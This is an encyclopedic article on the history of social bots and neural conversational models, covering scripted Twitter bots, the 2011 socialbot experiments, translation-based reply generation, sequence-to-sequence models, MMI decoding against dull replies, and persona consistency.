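# Neural conversational bots, persona-based dialogue and their use in social media accounts

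## Social bots and machine-written replies before 2015

A social bot is an account on a social platform, such as Twitter or Facebook, that software runs wholly or in part. The software may only post a weather forecast every morning, or it may follow people, answer their messages and pass for a person. Since 2015, bots have increasingly used neural dialogue models to write their replies. These models are neural networks that learn from recorded conversations to produce the next turn of a new one. Many of those recordings came from the same platforms where the bots later appeared. Engineers have also given the models personas, with background facts, a way of speaking and a manner towards others, so that the replies seem to come from one person.

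Social bots predate neural conversational models. For most of their early history, the software behind them often did not need to hold a conversation and could barely do so.

### What counts as a social bot

Researchers have never settled on one definition of a social bot. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) described it as a program that produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) used a narrower definition that requires the bot to pass itself off as human, which excludes an account that openly identifies itself as a weather bot. *Social Bots* (2017) used a broader one that includes accounts that people partly steer. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, still found no clear meaning for the word "bot".

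The broad sense is more useful, provided that imitation of humans and intent are kept separate. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a review of 103 papers on the subject. A joke-writing bot may produce very human sentences while its profile states that it is a bot, and a spam account may mean harm without trying to look human. An account is deceptive if it hides the fact that software runs it, regardless of how well the software writes.

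Some fake accounts are run without software. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, use "sockpuppet" for a false identity that a person usually operates by hand, and note that politically motivated sockpuppets are often called trolls. The best-known case they describe is the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers posting under invented profiles. A cyborg is a person assisted by software or a bot assisted by a person. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2010), in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, collected data on more than 500,000 accounts and found that cyborgs posted more than either humans or bots. Many cyborgs belonged to companies, which ran an automatic news feed all day and had an employee log in at times to talk to customers.

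That division of labour made sense at the time, because software could publish and people had to do the talking.

### How scripted bots worked

The oldest way to automate a reply is the keyword rule. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, played a psychotherapist by searching each message for words on a hand-written list. When it found one, it used a rule to turn the user's sentence into a reply, according to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation on dialogue systems. For example, such a rule might turn "I am worried about my exam" into "Why are you worried about your exam?" When no keyword matched, ELIZA used a stock phrase or repeated a line from earlier in the conversation. Covering more topics meant writing more rules, and their number grew very quickly.

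Twitter bots used simpler methods. Some answered every tweet containing a chosen keyword with the same generic reply, which could fit almost any message. Others copied posts from elsewhere or published many nearly identical messages in a short time, as Stieglitz and colleagues observe of spam bots. Any human reader could spot this repetition at once.

When Chu and colleagues sorted accounts by hand, they used these habits as criteria, checking for duplicate tweets, a lack of original content, and links unrelated to the surrounding text. They also checked how specific the tweets were. A person asked about the iPad might write "I like its large touch screen and embedded 3G network", while a bot would write only "I like it". Bots repeated themselves because they drew on a fixed list of phrases, and their replies were vague because a program that only matches keywords cannot respond to what the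 other person has said. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University set up Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish. Ferrara and colleagues recount that these accounts attracted thousands of followers, which turned out to be bots following accounts at random.

Anyone who scrolled through a scripted bot's posts could therefore see what it was. Two experiments from 2011 suggest that people rarely looked.

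In January and February 2011 the Web Ecology Project, a group of researchers studying web culture, had three teams compete to draw 500 unsuspecting Twitter users into contact with their bots. Teams earned one point for each target who followed their lead bot and three for each reply, mention or retweet (Wagner, Mitter and colleagues, *When social bots attack*, 2012). The winning bot, "James M. Titus", posed as a 24-year-old New Zealander who loved cats. Its builders, writing under pseudonyms in *Socialbots* (Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, 2012), explain that it sent the targets stock questions and met any answer with a random line such as "right on baby!" or "lolariffic". When one user named the old Grinch cartoon as a favourite Dr. Seuss story, the bot replied "Rock on" (Staub, *Experiments show how good they are at creating human interaction on Net*, 2011). The longest exchange ran to 12 tweets.

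Titus finished with 107 follows and 198 mentions, worth 701 points. The other teams, whose bots tried to behave more realistically, scored 183 and 170. One rival team launched a second account to warn the targets about Titus, and several targets asked Titus whether it was a bot. It gave its usual off-topic answers. Tim Hwang, who organised the contest, told the radio programme On the Media that people thought a human was dodging the question, and backed off.

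By the end, 202 of the 500 targets had interacted with at least one of the bots. That figure somewhat overstates the bots' success, because a follow alone counted as an interaction, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that some of the 87 people who responded on the second day had software that followed back automatically. The mentions are better evidence, and the builders attributed them to the medium, since oddness is easy to explain away in very short messages, and to the fact that Titus wasn't selling anything.

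The Facebook experiment involved even less conversation. In 2011, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 bots for eight weeks, which posted random quotations from a website as status updates. Of 5,053 strangers who received a friend request, 19.3% accepted. The bots then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those new friends, and 54.6% accepted. The rate rose towards 80% as the number of mutual friends increased. People accepted because of the profiles and mutual friends, and the text hardly mattered. Facebook blocked 20 of the accounts, all after users had flagged them as spam.

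Political bots often did not need to converse either. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe a 2011 Russian campaign in which bots drowned out discussion by flooding the hashtags activists were using. An operator who wanted an account to sustain an argument with someone still needed a person to write the replies.

### Building and scoring a sentence

A more advanced method than posting stored phrases is to assemble new sentences word by word. In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues ran 120 bots for a month. Half of them only re-posted other people's tweets, while the rest also posted sentences from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word at random, weighted by how often it followed the preceding words in a sample of text.

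The paper illustrates the idea with a sample of three sentences, "I like turtles", "I like rabbits" and "I don't like snails". After "I", the next word is "like" two times out of three and "don't" once. After "don't" it is always "like", and after "like" each of the three animals has a one-in-three chance. The generator can therefore produce "I don't like rabbits", which is not in the sample, with probability 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/9. The bots on Twitter used a version based on three-word sequences. It produced "take me to fernandos and you'll see" and many sentences that broke off or changed subject halfway. Twitter caught 31% of the 120 accounts within the month, though that figure combines the accounts that only copied text with those that also generated it.

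A Markov generator is a small language model, a system that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. The probabilities come from training on examples. A Markov generator is trained by counting which tokens follow which in the examples, while a neural network is trained by adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time so that the tokens people wrote become more probable.

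Neural networks also replace each token with an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Much of what a network learns about "gorgeous" therefore carries over to "delicious", whereas a table of counts stores the two words as separate entries.

A dialogue model works the same way, except that its predictions also depend on the message it has to answer. For a message m and a reply made of tokens r₁ to rₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

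P(r | m) = P(r₁ | m) × P(r₂ | m, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | m, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

For the message "my exam is tomorrow", the candidate reply "good luck!" has three tokens, counting the exclamation mark. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the reply scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately. Here the natural logarithms are about −0.92, −0.69 and −0.22, which sum to −1.83, the logarithm of 0.16. A sum closer to zero means a more probable reply. A fourth token with probability 0.5 would halve the product to 0.08, so this method tends to favour short replies.

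Perplexity removes the effect of length. Dividing 1.83 by the three tokens gives 0.61, and raising e to that power gives about 1.84. On average, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.84 equally likely tokens. Researchers compute perplexity on human-written text that the model did not see in training, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a reply is worth reading, since a model can predict dull text very well.

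### Replying as translation

Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, adapted translation software to build the first system that generated its replies from recorded conversations. Earlier systems had copied or scripted theirs. Ritter and colleagues had noticed that a reply often parallels the message it answers. For example, someone writes that a soup "smells gorgeous" and a friend answers that it must look "delicious too". Translation software of the period used pairs of sentences in two languages to learn which phrases tended to correspond. Ritter and colleagues gave it pairs of tweets, with the message in place of the foreign sentence and the reply in place of its translation.

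Twitter supplied about 1.3 million conversations and suited the purpose better than chat rooms, where several conversations overlap and have to be separated. Twitter recorded which post each reply answered. Its users took turns as they would in email, but the 140-character limit kept the exchanges chatty. The opening post tended to make sense by itself, because its author was addressing all their followers rather than one person in the middle of a discussion. Most of Twitter was also public, and Freitas and colleagues put the share of users with open accounts at about 90%.

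The system chose a reply by combining several scores, including the probability of the reply given the message and the probability of the message given the reply. The second is high when the reply is specific to that message. The score with the largest weight came from a language model trained on replies, which measured how much the result read like a normal tweet. The system looked for the reply with the best total score using beam search, which builds replies piece by piece and keeps only a fixed number of the most promising partial versions at each step.

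Without modification, this method echoed the message. It answered the soup message with "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" The messages and replies were both in English, and people repeat each other's words, so most words were most strongly associated with themselves. The researchers removed every phrase pair in which one phrase contained the other, and added a penalty for words that the message and the reply had in common.

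A second, more basic difficulty was that few words in a tweet could be matched to words in its reply. Translation software starts by matching individual words, and it found an average of 14 reliable matches per pair of French and English news sentences, but only 1.7 per pair of tweet and reply. Replies often leave much of a message unanswered and include much that doesn't respond to any particular part of it. Ritter and colleagues therefore abandoned word matching and considered every pairing of phrases up to four tokens long. They used a statistical test to find the pairs that occurred together more often than chance would explain, and kept the five million strongest. These included "wish me luck" with "good luck", and "my birthday" with "happy birthday".

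The evaluation used raters hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each comparison used 200 fresh tweets. For each tweet, three raters picked the better of two possible replies.

| The translation system's reply against | Tweets on which most raters preferred the system |
|---|---|
| A random pick from replies seen at least twice in the data | 88.0% |
| The stored reply to the most similar message | 64.5% |
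| The stored reply most similar to the message itself | 59.3% |
| The same system with ordinary word matching | 57.7% |
| The reply a person had actually written | 14.5% |

The system's wins over stored replies surprised the researchers, because people had written the stored replies, while the system's own sentences were often ungrammatical. Raters seem to have cared more about relevance than grammar. The lopsided result in the first row also suggests this, since replies that turn up repeatedly are mostly things like "lol". In the last row, the human replies were harder to beat because Ritter and colleagues had removed off-topic ones. Still, raters only had to choose the better of two replies, not guess which one came from a machine, and they disagreed with each other a good deal.

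Hiring raters for every change to a system is slow, so the researchers also tried BLEU, the standard automatic score in translation. BLEU counts how many word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, a generated text shares with a human reference text. If the reference is "good luck with your exam", the reply "good luck on your exam" shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs. "You'll do great" is also a good reply, but it shares nothing and scores close to zero. Acceptable replies in conversation need not resemble each other the way acceptable translations do, and every system in the study scored below 2 out of 100. BLEU agreed with the raters about which system was better in all but one of the comparisons where it was available. In the one important exception, it ranked the better of the two retrieval methods above the translation system, which the raters preferred.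 Ritter and colleagues concluded that the score was not yet good enough to be useful. Later researchers kept using it, mostly because they had nothing better.

The system was also limited by its data, which included only the first two posts of each conversation. It could answer an opening message, but it had no record of earlier turns to draw on as a conversation continued. Its phrases came from many different people, so the replies did not represent any single speaker. Neural networks took over the task in 2015, still learning largely from Twitter.

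## Sequence-to-sequence dialogue models and the problem of dull replies, 2015

The neural networks that became the main way to generate replies in 2015 also came from translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Google researchers Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) introduced the sequence-to-sequence model, which encodes a sentence in one language as a list of numbers and then writes the translation one token at a time. It suited conversation because it needs no table of matching phrases, and Ritter and colleagues had found that few words in a tweet matched words in its reply. Trained on conversations, the new models wrote fluent answers to questions that were not in their training data, but they also produced "I don't know" far too often.

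### The encoder and the decoder

A sequence-to-sequence model consists of an encoder and a decoder, and in 2015 both were usually recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, after each token. The encoder's hidden state at the end of the message serves as a summary of the whole text. Sutskever and colleagues used a summary of 8,000 numbers for every sentence, regardless of length. Messages that mean the same thing should get similar summaries even if they share few words. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), which announced a tool for suggesting email replies, gives "Are you free tomorrow?" and "Does tomorrow work for you?" as an example.

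The decoder starts from that summary and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the program picks a token, the decoder updates its hidden state and computes the probabilities for the next one. The reply ends when the program picks an end marker.

Basic recurrent networks have trouble with long texts. During training, the program compares the network's predictions with the real text and passes a correction back through the earlier steps, but the correction tends to shrink on the way. If it halved at each step, only about a millionth would remain after 20 tokens, and the network would learn almost nothing about how the start of a message affects the reply.

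Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks reduce this problem by adding a second list of numbers, the cell, which can carry information across many steps with little change. Three gates control it, each producing values between 0 and 1 from the current token and the previous hidden state. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell to keep, the input gate how much new content to add, and the output gate how much of the cell to pass on to the hidden state. For a single number in the cell, the update is:

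new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate

hidden state = output gate × tanh(new cell)

The candidate is a new value computed from the current token and the previous hidden state. The tanh function squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. If the old cell holds 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5, and the candidate is −0.4, then the new cell holds 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. With the forget gate at 0.99, about 82% of a stored value would remain after 20 tokens.

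Sutskever and colleagues found that their LSTM translated English into French better when they reversed the word order of the English sentences, which raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. They could not fully explain this, but suspected that it helped to have the first English words next to the first French ones. Five such networks combined scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for an older type of system, which was phrase-based.

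### Training and beam search

Researchers train dialogue models on recorded pairs of messages and replies. At each position in the reply, the decoder receives the real preceding tokens, and the program adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the real next token more probable. When the finished model is in use, there is no real reply to follow, so the decoder continues from the tokens already picked. A poor token early on therefore affects everything after it.

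Decoding turns the probabilities into a reply. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows about 10⁴³ different replies of ten tokens, far too many to score. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a better reply that starts with a less probable token.

Beam search, which Ritter and colleagues' system also used, reduces that risk. The program extends each partial reply in the beam with every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by total log probability, and keeps the top few. The number it keeps is called the beam size. A reply that reaches the end marker moves from the beam to a list of finished candidates, from which the program takes the most probable. For translation, Sutskever and colleagues found that a beam of two brought most of the benefit. In conversation, however, a more thorough search could make the replies worse.

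### A chatbot trained on a helpdesk and on films

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied the method to dialogue almost unchanged. The encoder can take the whole conversation so far as one text, so the model is not limited to answering an opening post, as Ritter and colleagues' system was. They trained one model on about 30 million tokens of chats from a company's IT helpdesk and another on 923 million tokens of film subtitles. The subtitle files did not record who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each sentence as a reply to the one before it, though the same character must often have spoken both.

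The helpdesk model had a perplexity of 8 on text it had not seen in training, and the subtitle model had a perplexity of 17. Models that count word sequences, like the Markov generators on Twitter, had perplexities of 18 and 28, respectively. In one sample session, the helpdesk model guided a user with a remote-access problem to a login page that solved it. In another, it asked whether the computer ran Windows XP or Windows 7 after the user had already said Linux.

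The model trained on subtitles answered general questions. When given "my name is david. what is my name?", it replied "david". It answered correctly that a cat has four legs, but wrongly that a spider has three. Most of the questions did not appear in the training data, so the model was not just looking up stored answers.

Vinyals and Le chose 200 questions and put them to their model and to CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based. Four human judges compared each pair of answers, and a result counted if at least three agreed. The neural model won on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, with 20 ties and 23 questions on which the judges disagreed. The neural model had a clear lead but won slightly less than half of the questions. The judges saw each question separately, so they could not penalise a model for contradicting itself.

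The neural model contradicted itself. It answered "i'm a lawyer" when asked "what is your job?" and "i'm a doctor" when asked "what do you do?" Both are ordinary lines for a film character, but nothing in the model tied its answers to one character. Vinyals and Le called the lack of a consistent personality perhaps a more serious drawback than the short and sometimes unsatisfying answers. A year later, researchers tried to fix this inconsistency with speaker embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that each represent one speaker.

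Vinyals and Le also conceded that they had trained for "the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information and get things done, often over many turns, but the model learned only to predict the next piece of text.

### Why the most probable reply is a dull one

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. The model's top answer to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with a score of −0.79. "I'm fine" scored −1.06, and "Twenty-five", a sensible answer, was much further down the list at −1.64. The three best answers to "what is your name?" were all versions of "I don't know". Over a whole set of film dialogues, four stock phrases, including "I don't know what you are talking about" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's replies.

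A model can produce this result even if it has learned the proportions in its data perfectly. Suppose 100 film characters answer the question about age. Ninety give an age, with two characters for each of 45 different ages, and five say "I don't know". An accurate model gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each age 2%. Beam search looks for the most probable reply, so it returns "I don't know" even though 90% of the characters gave an age. Differences in wording split the specific answers further, because "Twenty-five" and "I'm twenty-five" count as separate replies.

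Training also raises the probability of a generic reply after almost every kind of message. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over the tokens, so the bias towards short replies cannot explain the ranking.

An early version of Smart Reply, Google's email tool, had the same fault. According to Google Research, it suggested "I love you" in response to seemingly anything because the phrase is very common in email and was a safe choice when the model's confidence was low.

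Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested whether having many equally good answers causes dull replies. They used English–German translation, where the same kind of network normally produces sentences of about the right length. They shuffled some of the German sentences so that many English sentences had an unrelated "translation". The network could then no longer predict which of many outputs belonged to an input, roughly as in conversation.

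With correct pairs, the network's translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones. The figure fell to 92.6% when three quarters of the pairs were shuffled and to 74% when all of them were, and the words became more common and less varied. The figure for a dialogue model trained on film scripts was 81.3%. The experiment supports the explanation, but most of the effect appeared only when all the pairs were shuffled and the English was unrelated to the German, and real replies are not that random. Wei and colleagues claim to have found only one possible cause.

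### Scoring a reply by mutual information

Li and colleagues argued that the fault lay in what the search was looking for. They write S for the message (the source) and T for the reply (the target). Ordinary decoding looks for the reply with the highest log p(T | S), the log probability of the reply given the message. They proposed maximum mutual information (MMI) instead, which looks for the reply with the highest value of:

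log [ p(S, T) / ( p(S) × p(T) ) ]

The fraction compares how often the message and the reply occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other. A reply that is equally likely after any message scores zero. Because p(S, T) equals p(S) × p(T | S), the p(S) cancels and leaves log p(T | S) − log p(T). The second term measures how common the reply is overall, and a language model trained on replies alone can supply it. Li and colleagues added a weight, λ (lambda), to control the size of the penalty:

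log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

They call this version MMI-antiLM, since it uses a language model in reverse, as a penalty. With λ at 0, it is ordinary decoding.

For "How old are you?", "I don't know" starts at −0.79 and "Twenty-five" at −1.64. The paper does not give their overall log probabilities, so suppose these are −1.0 for the common phrase and −3.0 for the rarer one. The scores become:

"I don't know": −0.79 + 1.0λ

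"Twenty-five": −1.64 + 3.0λ

The specific answer scores higher when 2λ is greater than 0.85, or λ is greater than 0.425. At λ = 0.3, "I don't know" scores −0.49 and the specific answer scores −0.74, so the model still replies "I don't know". At λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.29 and −0.14, and the model gives an age.

A second version follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule that relates the probability of T given S to the probability of S given T. In logarithms it reads:

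log p(T) = log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T)

Substituting this into the first formula gives:

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T) − λ log p(S)

The last term depends only on the message, so it is the same for every candidate reply and can be dropped. What remains is MMI-bidi, short for bidirectional:

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

The new term, p(S | T), is the probability of the message given the reply. Someone who overhears only "Twenty-five" has a fair chance of guessing that the question was about age, while "I don't know" could answer almost any question. Ritter and colleagues had included the same quantity among the scores in their translation system. Li and colleagues estimated p(S | T) by training a second network on the same data with messages and replies swapped.

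The two versions would rank replies identically if every probability were exact. In practice, separate networks estimate these probabilities, and each version has its own problem.

MMI-antiLM can produce ungrammatical replies because it penalizes any text that the language model finds probable, including grammatical text. In theory log p(T | S) should rule out ungrammatical replies as long as λ is below 1, but Li and colleagues found that some slipped through. The errors tended to come late in a reply, where the message has less influence on the decoder and the language model dominates. The first few words largely determine what kind of reply follows, so the researchers applied the penalty only to the first few tokens, which discourages openings such as "I don't" without harming the grammar later in the reply.

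MMI-bidi cannot guide the search directly, because p(S | T) requires a finished reply and the search has only fragments. Li and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary beam search with a beam of 200 to get complete candidates, then reranked them using both terms. Candidates from an ordinary search are mostly grammatical, so the top-ranked reply usually is too. However, reranking can only choose from these candidates, so the result will be dull if they all are.

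Both versions also included a term for length. Neither changed how the main network was trained, so Li and colleagues could try different values of λ without retraining it.

Google's engineers made much the same correction to Smart Reply, adjusting each candidate's probability for how common the reply was in general. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) report in *Smart Reply* that the generic "Yes!" then dropped out of the top ten for a sample message. The tool also chose only from a prepared list of replies, to avoid bad grammar and unwanted familiarity such as "thanks hon!". By 2016 it was helping with 10% of the replies that people sent from the mobile version of Inbox, Google's email app. Unlike a bot that posts by itself, Smart Reply left a person to choose and send each reply.

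### Results on Twitter and film subtitles

For the main test, Li and colleagues trained on 23 million snippets of Twitter conversation from the summer of 2012. They measured variety with two scores, distinct-1 and distinct-2, which are the number of different words and different word pairs in a model's replies, each divided by the total number of words. If a model's only replies are "I am fine" and "I am tired", the six words include four different words, giving a distinct-1 of 0.67, and three different word pairs, giving a distinct-2 of 0.5.

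| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | Judges' margin in favour of MMI-bidi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.11 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, greedy | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.08 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 | not compared |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 | – |
| Ritter and colleagues' translation system | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 | 0.29 |
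| The translation system with neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 | 0.28 |

MMI-bidi raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. Greedy decoding also did better than beam search with a beam of 200, although it is a cruder way of finding the most probable reply. This suggests that the most probable reply is the wrong target. Li and colleagues rejected sampling, which adds variety by drawing each token at random according to its probability, because they saw it as adding noise to an inadequate objective.

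Five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 messages. The margin in the table is the average difference between the two systems' ratings, with zero meaning no preference. The margin of 0.11 over the ordinary model is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). The judges were told to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so they were rewarding the quality that MMI is designed to increase. In a separate test without that instruction, judges gave MMI-bidi an average of 3.84 out of 5 but did not rate the other systems.

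The older translation system had the most varied vocabulary, with or without neural reranking, yet it lost to MMI-bidi by the widest margin. A system can easily produce varied words if they don't have to make sense, so the distinct scores can detect repetition but can't measure whether replies are any good. The scores also penalize length. Li and colleagues divided the distinct counts by the number of words so that long replies would not look more varied, but words recur more in longer texts, which lowers the score. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found that this unfairly disadvantages models with longer replies, and proposed an adjusted version that agreed better with human ratings.

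The paper's randomly chosen examples are mixed. When someone on Twitter asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the ordinary model replied "I don't even know". MMI-bidi replied "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is livelier and mentions a length of time but doesn't answer the question. To "I'm waiting!! I have even got biscuits waiting for you??", the ordinary model replied that it had no idea what the person was talking about, while MMI-bidi replied "I'll send you a pic when I get home xx". Vagueness was one of the signs Chu and colleagues had used to tell bots from people in 2010. A bot that wrote like MMI-bidi would no longer show that sign, but its replies might still puzzle anyone who expected a relevant answer.

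On film dialogue, MMI-antiLM worked better than MMI-bidi, raising BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74 (36%) and distinct-2 from 0.0136 to 0.066. MMI-bidi reached a BLEU score of 1.44. The paper gives this as a gain of 28.2%, but 1.44 is only 12.5% more than 1.28. A score of 1.64 would match the printed percentage, so one digit of the score may be wrong. In either case MMI-bidi came second, which Li and colleagues attributed to its dependence on the candidate list. On subtitles, the ordinary model's candidates were so conservative that reranking them could do little to improve the replies.

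### Finding more varied candidates

Beam search often fills its list with near-copies. A high-scoring partial reply can have several continuations that all score above the best continuation of any other, and the search then drops the other partial replies. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) addressed this by penalizing siblings, or continuations of the same partial reply. The program ranks siblings by probability and lowers each one's score by its rank times a constant, γ (gamma).

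Suppose the beam size is two and the partial replies to "How old are you?" are "I" and "About". With made-up log probabilities and γ set to 0.5, the next step could look like this:

| Continuation | Log probability | Rank among siblings | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't | −1.3 | 1 | −1.8 |
| I can't | −1.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| About twenty | −1.8 | 1 | −2.3 |
| About thirty | −2.4 | 2 | −3.4 |

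Ordinary beam search keeps "I don't" and "I can't", so no reply that gives an age can reach the final list. With the penalty, the beam keeps "I don't" and "About twenty". This gives MMI reranking a specific candidate to choose, although the penalty alone does not rank it first.

The method helped most when combined with reranking. On film dialogue, the penalty then raised BLEU from 1.88 to 2.21, and from 1.17 to 1.68 for messages whose real reply was long. Ordinary beam search had produced long candidates that were almost identical. Another version trained a small network to choose γ separately for each message. Judges preferred its replies to those of standard beam search in 62% of comparisons and preferred the standard replies in 16%, though they had again been told to favour specific replies.

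Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divided the beam into groups. The first group searches as usual. Each later group loses points for picking tokens that earlier groups have already picked at the same position, so the groups drift apart:

score = log probability − λ × number of earlier picks of the same token

This λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the one in MMI. A very high value overrides the model's probabilities and damages the grammar, but values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked for most tasks. Vijayakumar and colleagues tested the method on image captions, questions about images, and translation, but not on conversation. People preferred its captions to those of ordinary beam search 60% of the time overall, about 50% for simple pictures and 83% for complex ones, which suggests that variety is most useful when there are many good things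 to say.

Google's prototype once offered three replies that meant the same thing: "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow". Kannan and colleagues grouped replies by intent, such as thanking or declining, so that the suggestions would differ in meaning.

### Other explanations of dullness

In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) reviewed three of the explanations researchers had offered for dull replies and added a fourth. They agreed with the criticism of the usual training objective but found MMI cumbersome because it needs an extra network, weights tuned separately from training, and a slow beam search of width 200. The complaint about speed is only partly fair, because Li and colleagues reported that a beam of 20 worked nearly as well.

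Some researchers blamed dull replies on a lack of variability in the model, which always computes the same probabilities for the same message. They gave the decoder an additional list of random numbers so that one message could lead to different replies. Jiang and de Rijke objected that the variety comes from the random numbers and that the underlying model is no better than before.

Another explanation was that the message has too little influence on the decoder. Many later models used attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder draw on the encoder's hidden state for each token of the message instead of a single summary. Attention can concentrate on one part of the message and give little weight to the rest, so some researchers used several attention mechanisms in parallel to cover different parts. Attention does not always help, as Vinyals and Le had tried it on the subtitles and seen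 no significant improvement in perplexity.

Jiang and de Rijke themselves suggested that models give dull replies because they are over-confident. They plotted a model's token probabilities as it wrote a reply and saw the top probability climb from one token to the next, until the model began to repeat itself. They proposed penalising very confident predictions during training. The evidence was thin, since the plots covered a single message, and nobody had yet tested the remedy against dull replies.

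These diagnoses are compatible, partly because "dull" covers two faults. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, pointed out that replies can be varied but uninformative, as when a model alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest", or informative but repetitive, as when it always says "I like music". They criticised MMI for treating the two faults as one problem and for only re-scoring replies after training. Their method rewarded the network during training for replies from which a second network could reconstruct the message, and separately for replies that were hard to tell from human ones. It improved both informativeness and diversity in tests on Reddit and Twitter conversations.

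### Repetition in current chat models

Today's chat models are criticized for often giving the same answers. The answers have content, as "I like music" does, and the models rarely respond to a simple question with "I don't know what you are talking about". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

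Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed the measurement in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell how unusual it is. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Rewording the request reliably made the answers more varied.

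The sameness seems to begin early in training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined models at successive stages and found strong repetition as soon as the models had learned to follow instructions, before any training on human preferences. They then took a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it the format of a metaphor, using examples about other topics. It already repeated certain images for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and a river remained the most common image for time, at 48% of answers. The model picked up the sandwich comparison only with five to seven copies of the example.

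## Giving the model a consistent speaker, 2016

*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) showed how a chatbot could give inconsistent answers about itself. Its example was a sequence-to-sequence model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The model answered "Where do you live now?" with "I live in Los Angeles", "In which city do you live now?" with "I live in Madrid", and "In which country do you live now?" with "England, you?" In other answers, it was born in Canada and grew up in Texas. Vinyals and Le had already met this problem when their film model was a lawyer in one answer and a doctor in the next. The five researchers who had proposed MMI, the scoring rule against generic replies, wrote the new paper with one more colleague. Their earlier work had made the problem easier to see, because generic replies such as "I don't know" don't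 contradict each other.

Each answer is good on its own. The answers conflict because the model learned from many people's replies, and the training data didn't mark which replies came from the same person. A sentence to be translated usually has one meaning to convey, but "How old are you?" has many valid answers. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that a model may have seen "23", "27" and "40", all of which are valid.

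Decoding then picks the most probable reply to each question separately. Suppose that 4% of the recorded replies to "Where do you live now?" name Los Angeles and 3% name Madrid, while the figures are reversed for "In which city do you live now?" A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will answer Los Angeles to the first question and Madrid to the second.

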